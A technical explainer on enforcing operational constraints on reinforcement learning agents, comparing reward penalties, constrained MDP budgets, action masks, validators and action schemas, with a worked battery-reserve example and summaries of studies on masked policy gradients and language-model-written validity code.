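# Enforcing operational constraints on reinforcement learning agents with validators, action masks and action schemas written by language models

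## Learned policies, operational constraints and three ways to enforce them

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game, a power plant or a web shop, and receives a numerical score after each action. Training adjusts the agent to earn a higher total score. The method does not distinguish actions that score badly from actions the agent must not take. Engineers therefore often place ordinary code between the agent and the environment to block actions that are impossible, unsafe or against the rules. Around 2025, researchers began using language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text, to write this code too.

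### States, actions and the softmax

At each step the agent observes a state, picks an action and receives a reward. The usual mathematical form is the Markov decision process, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define by five items: the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, the reward function r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent's goal is the highest expected sum of discounted rewards,

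J(π) = E( Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ),

where π is the policy, the learned function that gives each possible action a probability in the current state.

In a simple example, a battery holds between 0 and 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and trades with the grid. Every hour on the hour, the agent may charge 2 kWh, hold, discharge 2 kWh or discharge 4 kWh, and each action finishes by the next hour. The state is the clock time and the stored energy. The reward is the money the battery makes in that hour, which is negative when it buys electricity. One rule from outside the market requires the battery to hold at least 6 kWh at 18:00, because a building relies on it for emergency power.

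The policy is usually a neural network. It puts out one raw score per action, a logit, and a fixed formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b)),

where z(a) is the logit of action a and the sum runs over all the actions b. Suppose that it is 17:00, the battery holds 8 kWh, power is expensive, and training has pushed up the scores for selling.

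| Action | Logit | Probability | Stored at 18:00 | Reserve of 6 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge 2 | 0 | 0.08 | 10 | kept |
| Hold | 0 | 0.08 | 8 | kept |
| Discharge 2 | 1 | 0.22 | 6 | kept |
| Discharge 4 | 2 | 0.61 | 4 | broken |

This policy breaks the reserve rule about six times in ten. More training can lower that rate, but an exponential is never zero, so the softmax always gives the forbidden action some probability. If the logit for "discharge 4" fell to −5, the probability would be about 0.0014. A battery that reached this state every evening would then break the rule about once in two years, and a fleet of a thousand such batteries would break it about 520 times a year. An operator can skip the random draw and always execute the action with the highest score. This prevents violations caused by random sampling, but if "discharge 4" has the highest score, the battery breaks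 the rule every time it is in that state.

During training, the randomness makes the agent try actions that look poor so far, which is called exploration. The agent needs to do this because it learns what an action is worth only by trying it. An untrained network gives all four actions roughly equal scores, so from 8 kWh at 17:00 it would break the reserve about one time in four, which does no harm in a simulator.

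A language model that plays a game or operates a website step by step is also a policy. It builds each action one word fragment at a time, using a softmax over the candidates for the next fragment, and nothing in that procedure restricts it to actions the environment accepts. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) reports that illegal moves accounted for 78% of the losses of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2025, in a chess competition on Kaggle's Game Arena.

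### Cannot, must not, better not

An operational constraint is a rule on which actions the agent may execute in a given state or after a given history. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, an agent has to "focus on" the thermometer before it focuses on the object under test, and the wrong order can end the episode at once. *MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show that a constraint has to account for earlier actions, since they can determine whether the same action is acceptable or ends the episode.

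People give three reasons for keeping an agent from an action, which are worth distinguishing: feasibility, safety and preference. A battery holding 2 kWh cannot discharge 4 kWh, whatever the policy outputs, so that action is infeasible. Discharging 4 kWh at 17:00 from a battery holding 8 kWh is feasible but unsafe, because it leaves the building 2 kWh short. Selling at noon when the price will double by evening breaks no rule but is a poor trade, so avoiding it is a matter of preference.

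Feasibility and safety requirements should be constraints. Preferences belong in the reward because they have exceptions that the agent is meant to learn (on some days noon is the best hour to sell). In *A-LAMP*, Je-Gal, Yi and Lee (2025) make a similar distinction, describing constraints as "the non-negotiable limits that bound behavior", with safety and capacity as examples. The environment handles infeasible actions somehow even if the engineer does not. It may ignore them, trim them to the nearest possible value or, as in chess, declare the game lost. It does not react this way to a breach of the reserve rule, so the battery discharges and the agent collects the money.

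### Penalties, budgets and blocking

The simplest way to handle a constraint is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agent violates it. *Balancing SoC in Battery Cells using Safe Action Perturbations* (2025) trains a fast-charging controller this way. The reward is −0.1 for every time step, minus 100 times the voltage violation and minus 5 times the temperature violation. One unit of voltage violation therefore lowers the reward as much as 1,000 extra time steps of charging. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a set of test problems that includes a grid with batteries, also penalizes the agent when state variables leave their safe intervals.

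An agent that maximises reward will break a rule when the extra reward exceeds the penalty. In the battery example, "discharge 4" sells 2 kWh more than the largest permitted sale. At 0.30 euros per kWh that brings in an extra 0.60 euros in the hour, so a penalty of 1 euro deters it. When the price reaches 0.80 euros, the extra income is 1.60 euros, and breaking the rule earns more reward even after the penalty. The designer can raise the penalty to 1,000 euros, which far exceeds these gains, but the agent still has to break the rule to learn about the penalty, and the softmax still leaves the action some probability afterwards. The battery-charging controller combines its penalties with a safety layer that checks each current before the battery receives it.

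A constrained Markov decision process replaces the price with a budget. Alongside the reward, the designer defines a cost c(s, a), for instance 1 when the reserve is short and 0 otherwise, and asks for the policy that maximises J(π) subject to

E( Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ) ≤ d.

A common solution is to bring back the penalty and tune its weight, λ, automatically. The algorithm trains on the reward r − λc, raising λ when the average cost is above d and lowering it when the average cost is below d. Kushwaha and colleagues describe λ as the "price" of a violation.

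However, the limit applies only to the average. If each day is one run, there is no discounting and d is 0.1, a policy that sells the reserve every tenth evening meets the constraint exactly, with 36 or 37 breaches a year. It may even be the best policy available, since the optimum of a constrained problem can require the agent to randomise. *ProSh* (2025) argues against hard blocking with a small example in which the best policy takes the costly action half the time, for an expected cost of 0.5 and an expected reward of 0.5. Blocking that action outright would exclude the best policy. The argument is good for costs that average out, such as wear or fuel, but it does not hold for emergency power, because having 10 kWh on Monday does not help a building that is short of the 6 kWh it needs on Tuesday.

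In theory, a budget of zero would rule out violations, because non-negative costs average to zero only if practically all of them are zero. But the algorithm approaches such a policy by raising λ after violations have occurred, and a softmax policy never fully reaches it. Some methods limit the cost of individual steps instead of the whole run. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) bounds the expected cost at each step, and *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) bounds the largest cost along a run with high probability. Both are stricter than a budget for the total cost, but neither inspects an action before the agent takes it.

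Enforcement at execution uses code between the policy and the environment to check each action and block any that breaks the rule, however high its score. Kushwaha and colleagues note that limits that must hold at every step are hard to learn and "often enforced via external mechanisms".

In a battery study by Omidi, Mishra and Almassalkhi (2026), *Battery Energy Storage Sizing in PV Ramp-Rate Smoothing*, fixed limits determine which actions are permitted and a learned policy chooses among them. The battery sits beside a solar plant whose output may change by at most 10% of its rated power per minute, so it has to absorb power when the sun comes out and supply power when a cloud passes. Every minute, the controller computes the ranges of battery power allowed by the ramp limit, the power converter and the stored energy, then maps the policy's output to a point that lies in all three. On data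 from three real solar sites, this controller needed 47.5 to 62.6% less storage capacity than a conventional ramp-rate controller. If the three ranges have no point in common, no action satisfies all the limits. Omidi and colleagues treat this as a sign that the battery is too small, but the problem is not specific to batteries. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, list infeasibility and deadlock among the open questions for hard safety filters in general.

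Some engineers deliberately relax hard limits. Line currents and voltages in a power grid must stay within limits at every step, but *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) relaxes these limits into a cumulative safety objective. The paper argues that hard limits restrict exploration, and that a yes-or-no violation signal doesn't tell the policy in which direction to improve. The point about exploration is fair. The objection to the yes-or-no signal applies to limits that the agent discovers by crossing them, but it is much weaker when code stops the action beforehand.

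For language-model agents, the counterpart of a penalty is a rule stated in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues kept the model, the evidence from past failures and the number of allowed actions fixed, and varied only whether the agent was given the lesson as text or as executable code. With the correct rule in the prompt, the agent still broke it in 70% of ScienceWorld episodes, the same share as without it. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the share stayed at about 40%. With the rule as code, the shares were 0% on ScienceWorld and 1% on WebShop. The study counted violations with the same generated code that did the blocking, so the 0% shows only that the blocking worked. The rise in task scores, by 10.1 points on ScienceWorld and 8.0 on WebShop, is better evidence that the rules were sensible.

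### Masks, validators and schemas

The blocking code comes in three forms.

An action mask is a list of yes/no entries, one per action, that sets the probability of disallowed actions to zero before the policy chooses. For the battery at 17:00 with 8 kWh, the mask is yes, yes, yes, no, and the probability that "discharge 4" had goes to the three permitted actions, which also affects what the policy learns. Masks need a finite list of actions. People write them from knowledge of the domain or train a separate model to produce them, as *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) notes.

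A validator is a program that takes the state and one proposed action and returns whether the action is allowed. It is also called a guard, a verifier or a filter. Validators suit agents that compose their actions freely, because nobody has to list the possible actions in advance. The system also needs a way to handle refusals, usually by sending the agent a message and letting it try again.

A parameterised action schema is a template for actions, with a named type and typed, bounded parameters, such as discharge(amount) with an amount between 0 and 4 kWh. The agent can only act by filling in the template, so it cannot order a discharge of 7 kWh. The range that Omidi and colleagues recompute every minute works much like a schema whose bounds change with the state.

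Masks and validators can carry the same rule. In the notation of Zhao and colleagues, slightly simplified, the set of allowed actions after a history h is

{ a ∈ A(h) : G(h, a) = 1 },

where A(h) holds the actions that the environment offers and G is the validator, which returns 1 for allowed. Running G over every entry of a finite list produces the mask.

In any of these forms, the code can produce false accepts, which let through forbidden actions, and false rejects, which block permitted ones. Suppose the battery's validator should check that at least 6 kWh will remain after an action, but checks the current level instead. At 17:00, with 8 kWh stored, it would accept "discharge 4", and an hour later the battery would be below the required 6 kWh. A validator that demands 6 kWh at every hour of the day would wrongly reject the same discharge at 09:00, when there is ample time to recharge.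 Some false rejects are deliberate. Omidi and colleagues compute the energy limit from worst-case conversion losses, which gives up a little usable power to guarantee the bound. Others are errors. In an early WebShop trial by Zhao and colleagues, a language model that had seen only failed attempts wrote a rule that blocked 61.4% of successful attempts.

Neither error rate means much without the other, since a validator that refuses every action has no false accepts. False rejects are also harder to notice. In *AutoHarness*, a language model writes a function called is_legal_action() and repairs it using feedback from the game. An illegal move that the function approves triggers a repair, but a legal move that it refuses never reaches the game and so produces no feedback. A rule may also judge every action correctly by its immediate result and still let the battery reach a state, such as 2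 kWh at 17:00, where no constraint has been broken yet but a violation is unavoidable.

### Why hand the writing to a language model

Four actions and one reserve rule take a few minutes to code by hand, but the code fits only that battery. If the operator adds a second battery, five-minute steps or a different reserve at weekends, someone has to rewrite the code and check it for new mistakes. Lou and colleagues call hand-made checks for game-playing agents brittle and labour-intensive, with extra work for every new game, and their own collection has 145 games. Je-Gal and colleagues describe the same burden in industry, where experts have to reformulate the decision problem by hand when the operator of a wireless network switches its goal from performance to saving energy. In their system, one language-model component extracts the feasibility rules from a plain description of the task.

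The rules are often already written down, in a manual, a contract or a highway code, and language models are good at turning words into code. Written rules also carry conditions that a fixed number handles badly. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Wang, Fang and colleagues) gives the example "keep left unless overtaking", which may be phrased differently from one jurisdiction to the next. Its system uses language models to turn such sentences into costs whose expected total must stay within a budget, so it has the same weakness as other budgets, and the paper states that it gives no formal safety guarantee. Who writes the rule and how strictly the system applies it are separate choices. Most of the effort so far has gone into rewards, and *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks* (Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues, 2026) found less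 work on language models that produce action masks.

Code from a language model can run without errors and still be wrong. Je-Gal and colleagues tested their system 20 times on a drone-delivery task with an energy limit, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The generated code ran without syntax errors in 95% of the trials, the description of states, actions and rewards was correct and complete in 80%, and training produced a policy that completed the task in 45%. A syntax check would have missed nearly all of the failures. Some of them may be due to ordinary training problems, and newer models write better code.

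## Action masks and what a policy learns under them

At 10:00 the example battery holds 2 kWh. Eight hours remain for recharging, so the evening reserve doesn't rule out any actions yet, and the mask only has to enforce the capacity limits of 0 and 10 kWh. The battery can charge, hold or discharge 2 kWh, but it cannot discharge 4 kWh, so the mask's entries for these four actions are yes, yes, yes and no.

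### The masked softmax

If m(s, a) is 1 for an allowed action and 0 for a disallowed one, the masked policy is

π′(a | s) = m(s, a) exp(z(a)) / Σ m(s, b) exp(z(b)).

A blocked action adds nothing to the numerator or to the sum, and the remaining probabilities again add up to one.

| Action | Logit | Unmasked probability | Masked probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge 2 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Hold | 1 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
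| Discharge 2 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Discharge 4 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 |

Each permitted action's new probability is its old one divided by 0.80, the total for the three permitted actions before masking. The ratios between them stay the same, so "discharge 2" is 2.7 times as likely as "hold" in both columns.

In practice, programs overwrite a blocked action's logit with a huge negative number instead of multiplying by zero. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives the example of minus 100 million, whose exponential is so small that a computer rounds it to zero. If a faulty mask blocks all four actions, however, their logits become equal and the softmax gives each forbidden action a probability of 0.25. The code therefore has to check that the mask allows at least one action.

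Masks can enforce fairly intricate rules. *ZeroCode* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to design error-correcting codes, which protect data against noise, by adding one connection at a time to an empty grid. The mask blocks connections that already exist, and it can also block those that would close a short loop or give one part of the code more links than the hardware can handle.

### Why the gradient stays correct

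Most of the experiments below use policy-gradient methods. After the agent has acted, these methods raise the probability of actions that turned out better than usual and lower the probability of those that turned out worse. The direction of the change is

∇J = E( Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) A(sₜ, aₜ) ),

where ∇ is the derivative with respect to the network's parameters and A, the advantage, is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. The formula holds for any policy whose probabilities change smoothly with its parameters, provided that the same policy chose the actions.

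The masked policy meets this requirement because, in a given state, the mask either leaves a logit as it is or replaces it with a constant, and both operations have a derivative. Huang and Ontañón conclude that the usual formula, with π′ in place of π, gives the true gradient for the masked policy. Lee and colleagues note that this holds only if the mask does not depend on the policy's parameters. A mask that blocked every action with a probability below 5% would fail this condition, because changing the parameters would also change which actions are blocked, and the formula omits that effect. A function that a language model wrote before training and that reads only the clock and the stored energy meets the condition. The proof does not require the mask to be right, so if a mask wrongly blocks charging, the formula still gives the correct gradient, but for a battery that cannot charge.

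The policy update has to use the same mask as the action choice. Suppose the agent at 10:00 discharges 2 kWh and this action has an advantage of 1. With the masked softmax, the update pushes the four logits by −0.09, −0.24, +0.33 and 0. If the program chooses with the mask but updates with the ordinary softmax, it pushes them by −0.07, −0.20, +0.47 and −0.20. The second update lowers the logit of "discharge 4", even though the agent could not have chosen that action.

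This error remains after averaging over sampled actions. If all three permitted actions earned the same score c, there would be nothing to learn, and the correct updates would cancel. The mismatched updates average c(π′ − π), which for c = 1 is +0.02, +0.05 and +0.13 for the permitted actions and −0.20 for the blocked one. If c is negative, the signs reverse and training raises the blocked action's logit.

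The same mismatch occurs in language models. During training, they often write their answers under top-k or top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable word fragments at each step and so acts as a mask over the vocabulary. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (Wang, Steeves and Liu, 2026) measured the effect on a 9-billion-parameter model learning mathematics. The model had already trained for 20 steps with the mismatch and scored 78.7% on problems held back from training. After ten more updates with the full softmax it scored 75.3%, and after ten updates restricted to the sampled set of fragments it scored 84.2%. Part of that gain may be recovery from the earlier mismatch. Recovery is less likely to explain the results of longer runs with a 2-billion-parameter model, in which one run with the mismatch fell to zero accuracy by step 50, while runs with matching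 masks reached 69.2% at step 100.

A common correction reweights each sample by the ratio of its probabilities under the two distributions. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, it left 98% of the unwanted difference. The ratio can rescale the updates for fragments that the model sampled, but updates through the full softmax still change the scores of fragments that it could not sample. Their theorem on whether the policy becomes more or less random assumes that sampling removes the least likely options. It does not apply to constraint masks in general, because a safety rule may remove the most likely option.

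The remedy is to store the mask along with the sample. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) saves the sampling mask at every step and reapplies it in the update. This kind of mask depends on the model's own probabilities, so it can't be recomputed once an update has changed them. *Stale but Stable* (2026) writes the same correction as a logit of minus infinity for every excluded token, although its own experiments avoid the problem by sampling from the whole vocabulary. A constraint mask that depends only on the state can be recomputed later, but storing it is still safer, because a generated mask function might read the computer's clock instead of the recorded time and return a different mask when the update runs.

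### The strategy-game experiments

Huang and Ontañón's study (posted in 2020, published in 2022) is the usual reference for masking. They trained agents to harvest resources in µRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game, on maps from 4 × 4 to 24 × 24 squares. Agents earned one point for each harvest and one for each delivery. Each action consists of a square and an order for the unit on it. Usually only two squares hold a unit that the agent can command, so a square picked at random holds one 1 time in 8 on the smallest map and 1 time in 288 on the largest.

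The study compared masking with penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 point for each invalid action. It also tested masked agents after removing the mask, and agents that used the mask to choose actions but not to update the policy. The table gives average points per game over four training runs.

| Map | Best penalty setting | Mask | Mask removed after training | Mask in the choice only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
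| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 59.6 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 25.9 | 40.0 |
| 16 × 16 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 40.0 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 17.4 | 38.5 |

Penalties worked only on the smallest map, and only with some settings. With a penalty of 1 point, the agent on that map stopped choosing invalid units but also harvested nothing. It had learned to avoid penalties before learning that harvesting earns a reward.

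The agents with the mismatched update scored well, so a programmer who looked only at the final score could easily miss the error. On the smallest map, they even crossed to the other side for extra resources. But their policies changed far more from one update to the next, and on the largest map they needed 49% of the training time to reach 40 points, compared with 18% for agents with the correct update.

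Huang and Ontañón find the results without the mask mildly encouraging, because these agents still behaved usefully and beat the penalty agents on the three larger maps. The results are much worse as evidence about safety. On the largest map, the agent tried to command a unit that was not there about 150 times per game, in games of at most 200 steps. µRTS discards such orders, but a battery would carry out a forbidden discharge at 17:00.

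### Valid actions that training suppresses

Agents without masks learn slowly partly because they waste attempts on invalid actions. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, also identify how training suppresses valid actions. When it makes an action less likely in states where the action is invalid, it also makes it less likely in unvisited states where the agent will need it.

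Their example is a corridor with a staircase at the far end. The agent has to walk right to the stairs and then choose "descend". In the corridor "descend" does nothing, so training raises the score of "right" and lowers the score of "descend". The network computes its scores for all states from shared parameters and represents the staircase much like the corridor, so the score of "descend" falls at the staircase too. When the agent gets there, it hardly ever tries "descend".

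The proof concerns the last layer of the network, where the logit of action a in state s is φ(s) · w(a). Here φ(s) is a list of features that the earlier layers extract from s, and w(a) is a list of weights for a that is the same in every state. Let s* be an unvisited state where a is valid. Two conditions are enough for a to be suppressed in s*.

- **Dominance.** In every visited state, a is invalid and is worth less than the best valid action by some positive margin.
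- **Feature alignment.** φ(s*) · E( c(s) φ(s) ) > 0, where the average runs over the visited states and c(s) = π(a | s) |A(s, a)| measures how hard training pushes against a in each of them. In words, the new state shares features with the states where the agent has been learning to avoid the action.

Dominance makes the advantage of a negative wherever the agent has been, so an average update changes w(a) by −η E( c(s) φ(s) ), where η is the learning rate. The logit of a at s* then falls by

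κ = η φ(s*) · E( c(s) φ(s) ),

and feature alignment ensures that κ is positive. Let K be the sum of these falls over all the updates before the agent first reaches s*. Because the changes to the logits of all n actions add up to zero, the sum in the softmax cannot drop below its starting value. If every action began with probability 1/n, it follows that

π(a | s*) ≤ exp(−K) / n.

With 43 actions, the starting probability is 0.023, and K = 5 lowers the bound to 0.00016. The bound decreases exponentially in K, but not necessarily in training time. Each κ includes the probability that action a still has in the visited states, so K grows more slowly as a becomes rarer.

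Many algorithms add an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping choices random. Zabounidis and colleagues prove that a bonus with weight β keeps the action's probability at or above exp(−r / (β(1 − γ))), where r is the largest reward. For one of their networks, β is 0.002 and γ is 0.999, so with a largest reward of 1 the guaranteed minimum is exp(−500,000), which is effectively zero.

The dominance condition also limits which constraints the theorem covers. An impossible order wastes a step, so it is usually worse than a useful one. But an unsafe action may earn more reward than every permitted action, as "discharge 4" does at 17:00, and training without a mask then raises its score. Suppression is therefore mainly a problem with feasibility rules, and it affects safety rules only when the penalty for breaking them outweighs the gain.

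Zabounidis and colleagues tested the prediction in two games, using validity functions they wrote by hand from the rules. Craftax is a survival game with dungeons and 43 actions, typically with only five to eight of them valid at a time. Its "descend" action is valid only when the agent is on a ladder leading down and has killed eight monsters on that floor. Without a mask, the probability of "descend" in states where it was valid fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million steps, and it stayed below 0.01 for over 100 million. In MiniHack Corridor-5, a game of rooms and doors with 11 actions, the probability of opening a door next to the agent fell from 0.09 to below 0.001. With masks, the probabilities of both actions stayed at roughly 0.5 to 1.

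Most of this damage faded with more training. After a billion steps of Craftax, unmasked agents with three different network designs scored 26.9, 36.7 and 43.9 points, while masked agents with the same designs scored 30.4, 38.3 and 45.6. In a simpler version of the game, one design did slightly better without the mask. But at one decision an hour, a billion steps on a single battery would take more than 100,000 years, so an agent that learns on real equipment cannot train long enough to recover.

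### A policy that depends on its mask

A mask prevents suppression by stopping all updates against blocked actions, so the policy also receives no evidence that those actions are wrong. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) points out that training therefore lowers the score of a valid action that turns out badly but not the score of an invalid action. In the battery example, updates at 10:00 do not change the logit of "discharge 4". At 19:00, when the reserve rule no longer applies and power is expensive, selling 4 kWh pays well and training raises that logit. Shared parameters can carry the increase over to 10:00, where the mask hides it.

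Zabounidis and colleagues observed this in Craftax. Early in training, masked agents gave "descend" an underlying probability of about 0.3 to 0.5 in states where it was invalid. When the researchers removed the true mask after training, scores fell to −0.9 points for all three network designs, which is the score for losing nine points of health and achieving nothing. In MiniHack, scores fell from between 0.9 and 1.0 to between 0.1 and 0.3. The µRTS mask had covered only which unit to command and which to attack, so the agents had to learn the rest of each order themselves. That may be why they coped better without their mask than the Craftax and MiniHack agents did.

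Zabounidis and colleagues propose a feasibility classifier as a remedy. They add one small output per action to the network to predict whether that action is valid in the current state. During training, the true validity function provides the correct labels, and the true mask still restricts the agent's choices. Because the classifier shares its features with the policy, the network has to learn what distinguishes a staircase from a corridor. After training, the predictions can replace the mask.

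When the classifier wrongly rules out an action, the effect on the agent's behaviour depends on how likely the policy was to choose that action. The training therefore gives more weight to errors that would change the masked policy more. With this weighting, one network design scored 43.2 points in Craftax under predicted masks, compared with 21.2 under a standard weighting that ignores the policy.

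The paper reports a 2% loss in score from working without the true mask, comparing 43.2 with 43.9. However, the 43.9 belongs to a different agent, which trained without a mask and does not need one. The classifier agent scored 48.8 with the true mask and 43.2 with predicted masks, a drop of 11%. An operator who knows in advance that no mask will be available gains little in final score from this method, because training without a mask ended slightly ahead of it with two of the network designs and 1.7 points behind with the third.

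A predicted mask also does not strictly enforce constraints. The classifiers reached 99% accuracy. If that figure counts each action separately, the masks for 43 actions contain roughly four wrong entries in every ten states. Craftax ignores invalid actions, so the agent can tolerate these errors, but similar errors could leave a building without the emergency reserve it needs.

In *Diagnosing Constraint Awareness for Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning in MEC* (IFIP Networking 2026), Sayegh, Al Housseini and colleagues looked for signs of this dependence inside the policy. In their simulation, cars on a motorway send computing tasks to roadside servers, and an agent must pick a server with enough free capacity. They trained two agents that were identical except that one had a mask and the other a penalty for infeasible choices. The masked agent levelled off after about 500,000 steps at a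 reward of around 280. The penalised agent needed 900,000 steps, reached 240 to 250, and still made an infeasible choice about 3% of the time.

The researchers then used SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among its inputs, to measure which inputs each agent relied on. Inputs that determine feasibility, such as free capacity and task size, accounted for 0.597 of the total influence in the penalised agent and 0.519 in the masked one. This fits the idea that the mask reduces the reasoning the agent has to do, but the evidence is weak because the reported spreads of ±0.027 and ±0.056 overlap slightly and deciding which inputs count as feasibility inputs required judgment.

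A more practical test changed the conditions after both agents had trained with two to five servers. With up to six servers, the masked agent placed slightly more of the tasks than the penalised agent. With seven or more, and the same total capacity divided among them, the masked agent's share dropped sharply while the penalised agent's declined gradually. Heavier traffic produced a similar reversal. A mask recomputed from the new capacities still blocks every infeasible choice, but it cannot make the policy choose well among the feasible ones.

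Another approach keeps the mask but trains the policy to rely on it less. *Process-Knowledge-Embedded Safe DRL for Real-Time Dispatch* (Paizulamu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) schedules the furnaces and casting machines of a steel plant in five-minute steps. When the unmasked policy favours an excluded action, the method measures the share of on/off decisions that would have to change to make the action permitted. Training holds the average of this distance near a budget, using an automatically tuned weight like the λ of a constrained Markov decision process. With n on/off decisions, every correction changes at least one of them, so its distance is at least 1/n. An average distance of d therefore means that the unmasked policy puts at most nd of its probability on excluded actions, which gives the engineer an upper limit on how much the policy still relies on the mask.

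Paizulamu and colleagues also give more of a blocked action's probability to permitted actions that resemble it, whereas an ordinary mask divides that probability among the permitted actions in proportion to their existing probabilities. In the battery example, a rule of this kind would move more of the 0.20 from "discharge 4" to "discharge 2" and less to "charge 2".

When the validity function is ordinary code, the simplest option is to keep running it after training, since it takes very little compute. This works only if its inputs are still available. A simulator can provide the exact energy in every cell, while a real battery may provide only an estimate. A mask meant for operation should therefore use only quantities that the real equipment measures, and the agent should train with that same mask.

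### Masks for continuous actions

A real battery can discharge any amount up to its limit, so the allowed set is a range rather than a list. At 10:00 with 2 kWh stored, the agent's full range runs from charging 2 kWh to discharging 4 kWh, but it can discharge at most 2 kWh. Trimming larger discharge orders to 2 kWh keeps the battery within its limits but harms learning, because orders for 3 and 4 kWh then have the same result and the agent cannot tell which was closer to a good action.

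*Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) describes three alternatives. One, the ray mask, shrinks every proposed action towards the centre of the allowed range. With the centre at 0, a proposed discharge of 4 kWh becomes 2 kWh and one of 3 kWh becomes 1.5 kWh. Different proposals still give different results, and the ordinary policy gradient remains correct. Another, the generator mask, uses a linear formula to map numbers the policy chooses between −1 and 1 onto the allowed set. For the battery, 0.75 would become a discharge of 1.5 kWh. The generator mask also works for actions that limit each other, such as the thrusts of a drone's rotors.

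The distributional mask is the one most similar to the masked softmax. It sets the policy's probability density to zero outside the allowed set and scales up the rest. The correct gradient then includes the derivative of the total probability inside the set. Stolz and colleagues could not compute that derivative for the shapes they used, so they treated the total as a constant, which amounts to choosing actions with the mask and updating the policy without it. A follow-up paper, *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2025), reports that this shortcut severely degrades performance and develops better approximations. A single battery needs no approximation, because the total probability between its limits l and u is F(u) − F(l), where F is the cumulative distribution function of the policy's proposals.

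The 2024 experiments covered four simulated control tasks. In one, a walking robot had a power limit that more than 92% of its possible actions would break, and any breach ended the attempt. The robot scored about 1 point with ordinary training, 1,444 with the generator mask and 1,942 with the ray mask. The ray mask made computation 2.7 times slower. The distributional mask would have made it about 170 times slower, so the researchers left it out. On two drone tasks, replacing each disallowed action with a random allowed one worked about as well as masking.

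All three methods from 2024 require the set of allowed actions to be convex, which for a single quantity means a range without gaps. A diesel generator that must either be off or run above a minimum power has a gap between zero and that minimum. The follow-up paper handles such cases by restricting the policy's probability distribution to several separate ranges and weighting each range by the probability it contains.

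## Validators that check each proposed action

A mask has to cover every action before the policy chooses, whereas a validator V(s, a) only has to accept or refuse the one action a that the policy proposes in state s. For the example battery, a few lines are enough:

```
allowed(hour, stored, change):
    after = stored + change
    if after < 0 or after > 10: return no
    if hour is 17 and after < 6: return no
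    return yes
```

With four actions, an engineer can run this function four times and use the answers as a mask. Ten such batteries have 4¹⁰ joint actions, or about a million. If they share a grid connection with limited capacity, the program cannot check each battery separately, so a mask would take about a million checks every hour, while a validator takes one check per proposal.

The difference between checking one proposed action and checking every possible action is even larger when the agent writes free text. White has 20 legal first moves in chess, but a language model can answer with any string, so nobody can list every possible answer. A validator can also handle allowed sets of any shape. For example, a diesel generator can't run at power levels between zero and its minimum. This gap is awkward for continuous masks, but a validator needs only one more comparison in its code.

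The drawback is that a refusal leaves the system without an action. The system can then sample another action from the policy, use a fallback, choose the nearest allowed action, ask a language model again with a message, or stop.

### After a refusal

At 10:00 the battery holds 2 kWh, and the policy proposes the impossible "discharge 4" with probability 0.20. Suppose the program draws again until the validator accepts, and let p be the total probability of the allowed actions. The program can execute action a after the first draw, after one refusal, after two refusals and so on, so the probability of executing it is

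π(a | s) (1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …) = π(a | s) / p.

This is exactly the masked policy, and the program produces it without a list of actions. The average number of draws is 1/p, which is 1.24 here because p is 0.803.

The other responses produce different policies. The table shows how often the battery ends up doing each thing.

| Response to "discharge 4" | Charge 2 | Hold | Discharge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
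| Draw again (same as a mask) | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Substitute "hold" | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Substitute a random allowed action | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Move to the nearest allowed action | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.73 |

Drawing again becomes slow when the policy strongly prefers forbidden actions. At 17:00 with 8 kWh stored, p is 0.39, so the average rises to 2.6 draws, and a program that gives up after five draws would fail about 8% of the time. Hung, Sun and Hsieh (2025), in *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs*, warn that the loop can get stuck early in training, when the policy may propose almost no allowed actions. Any system that draws again therefore needs a limit on the number of draws and a fallback for when it reaches that limit.

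A fixed fallback action is the usual choice, but it has to pass the validator too. For example, at 17:00 with 4 kWh stored, even holding breaks the reserve rule, and the only allowed action is to charge. Stopping the battery also breaks the rule, because it has the same effect as holding.

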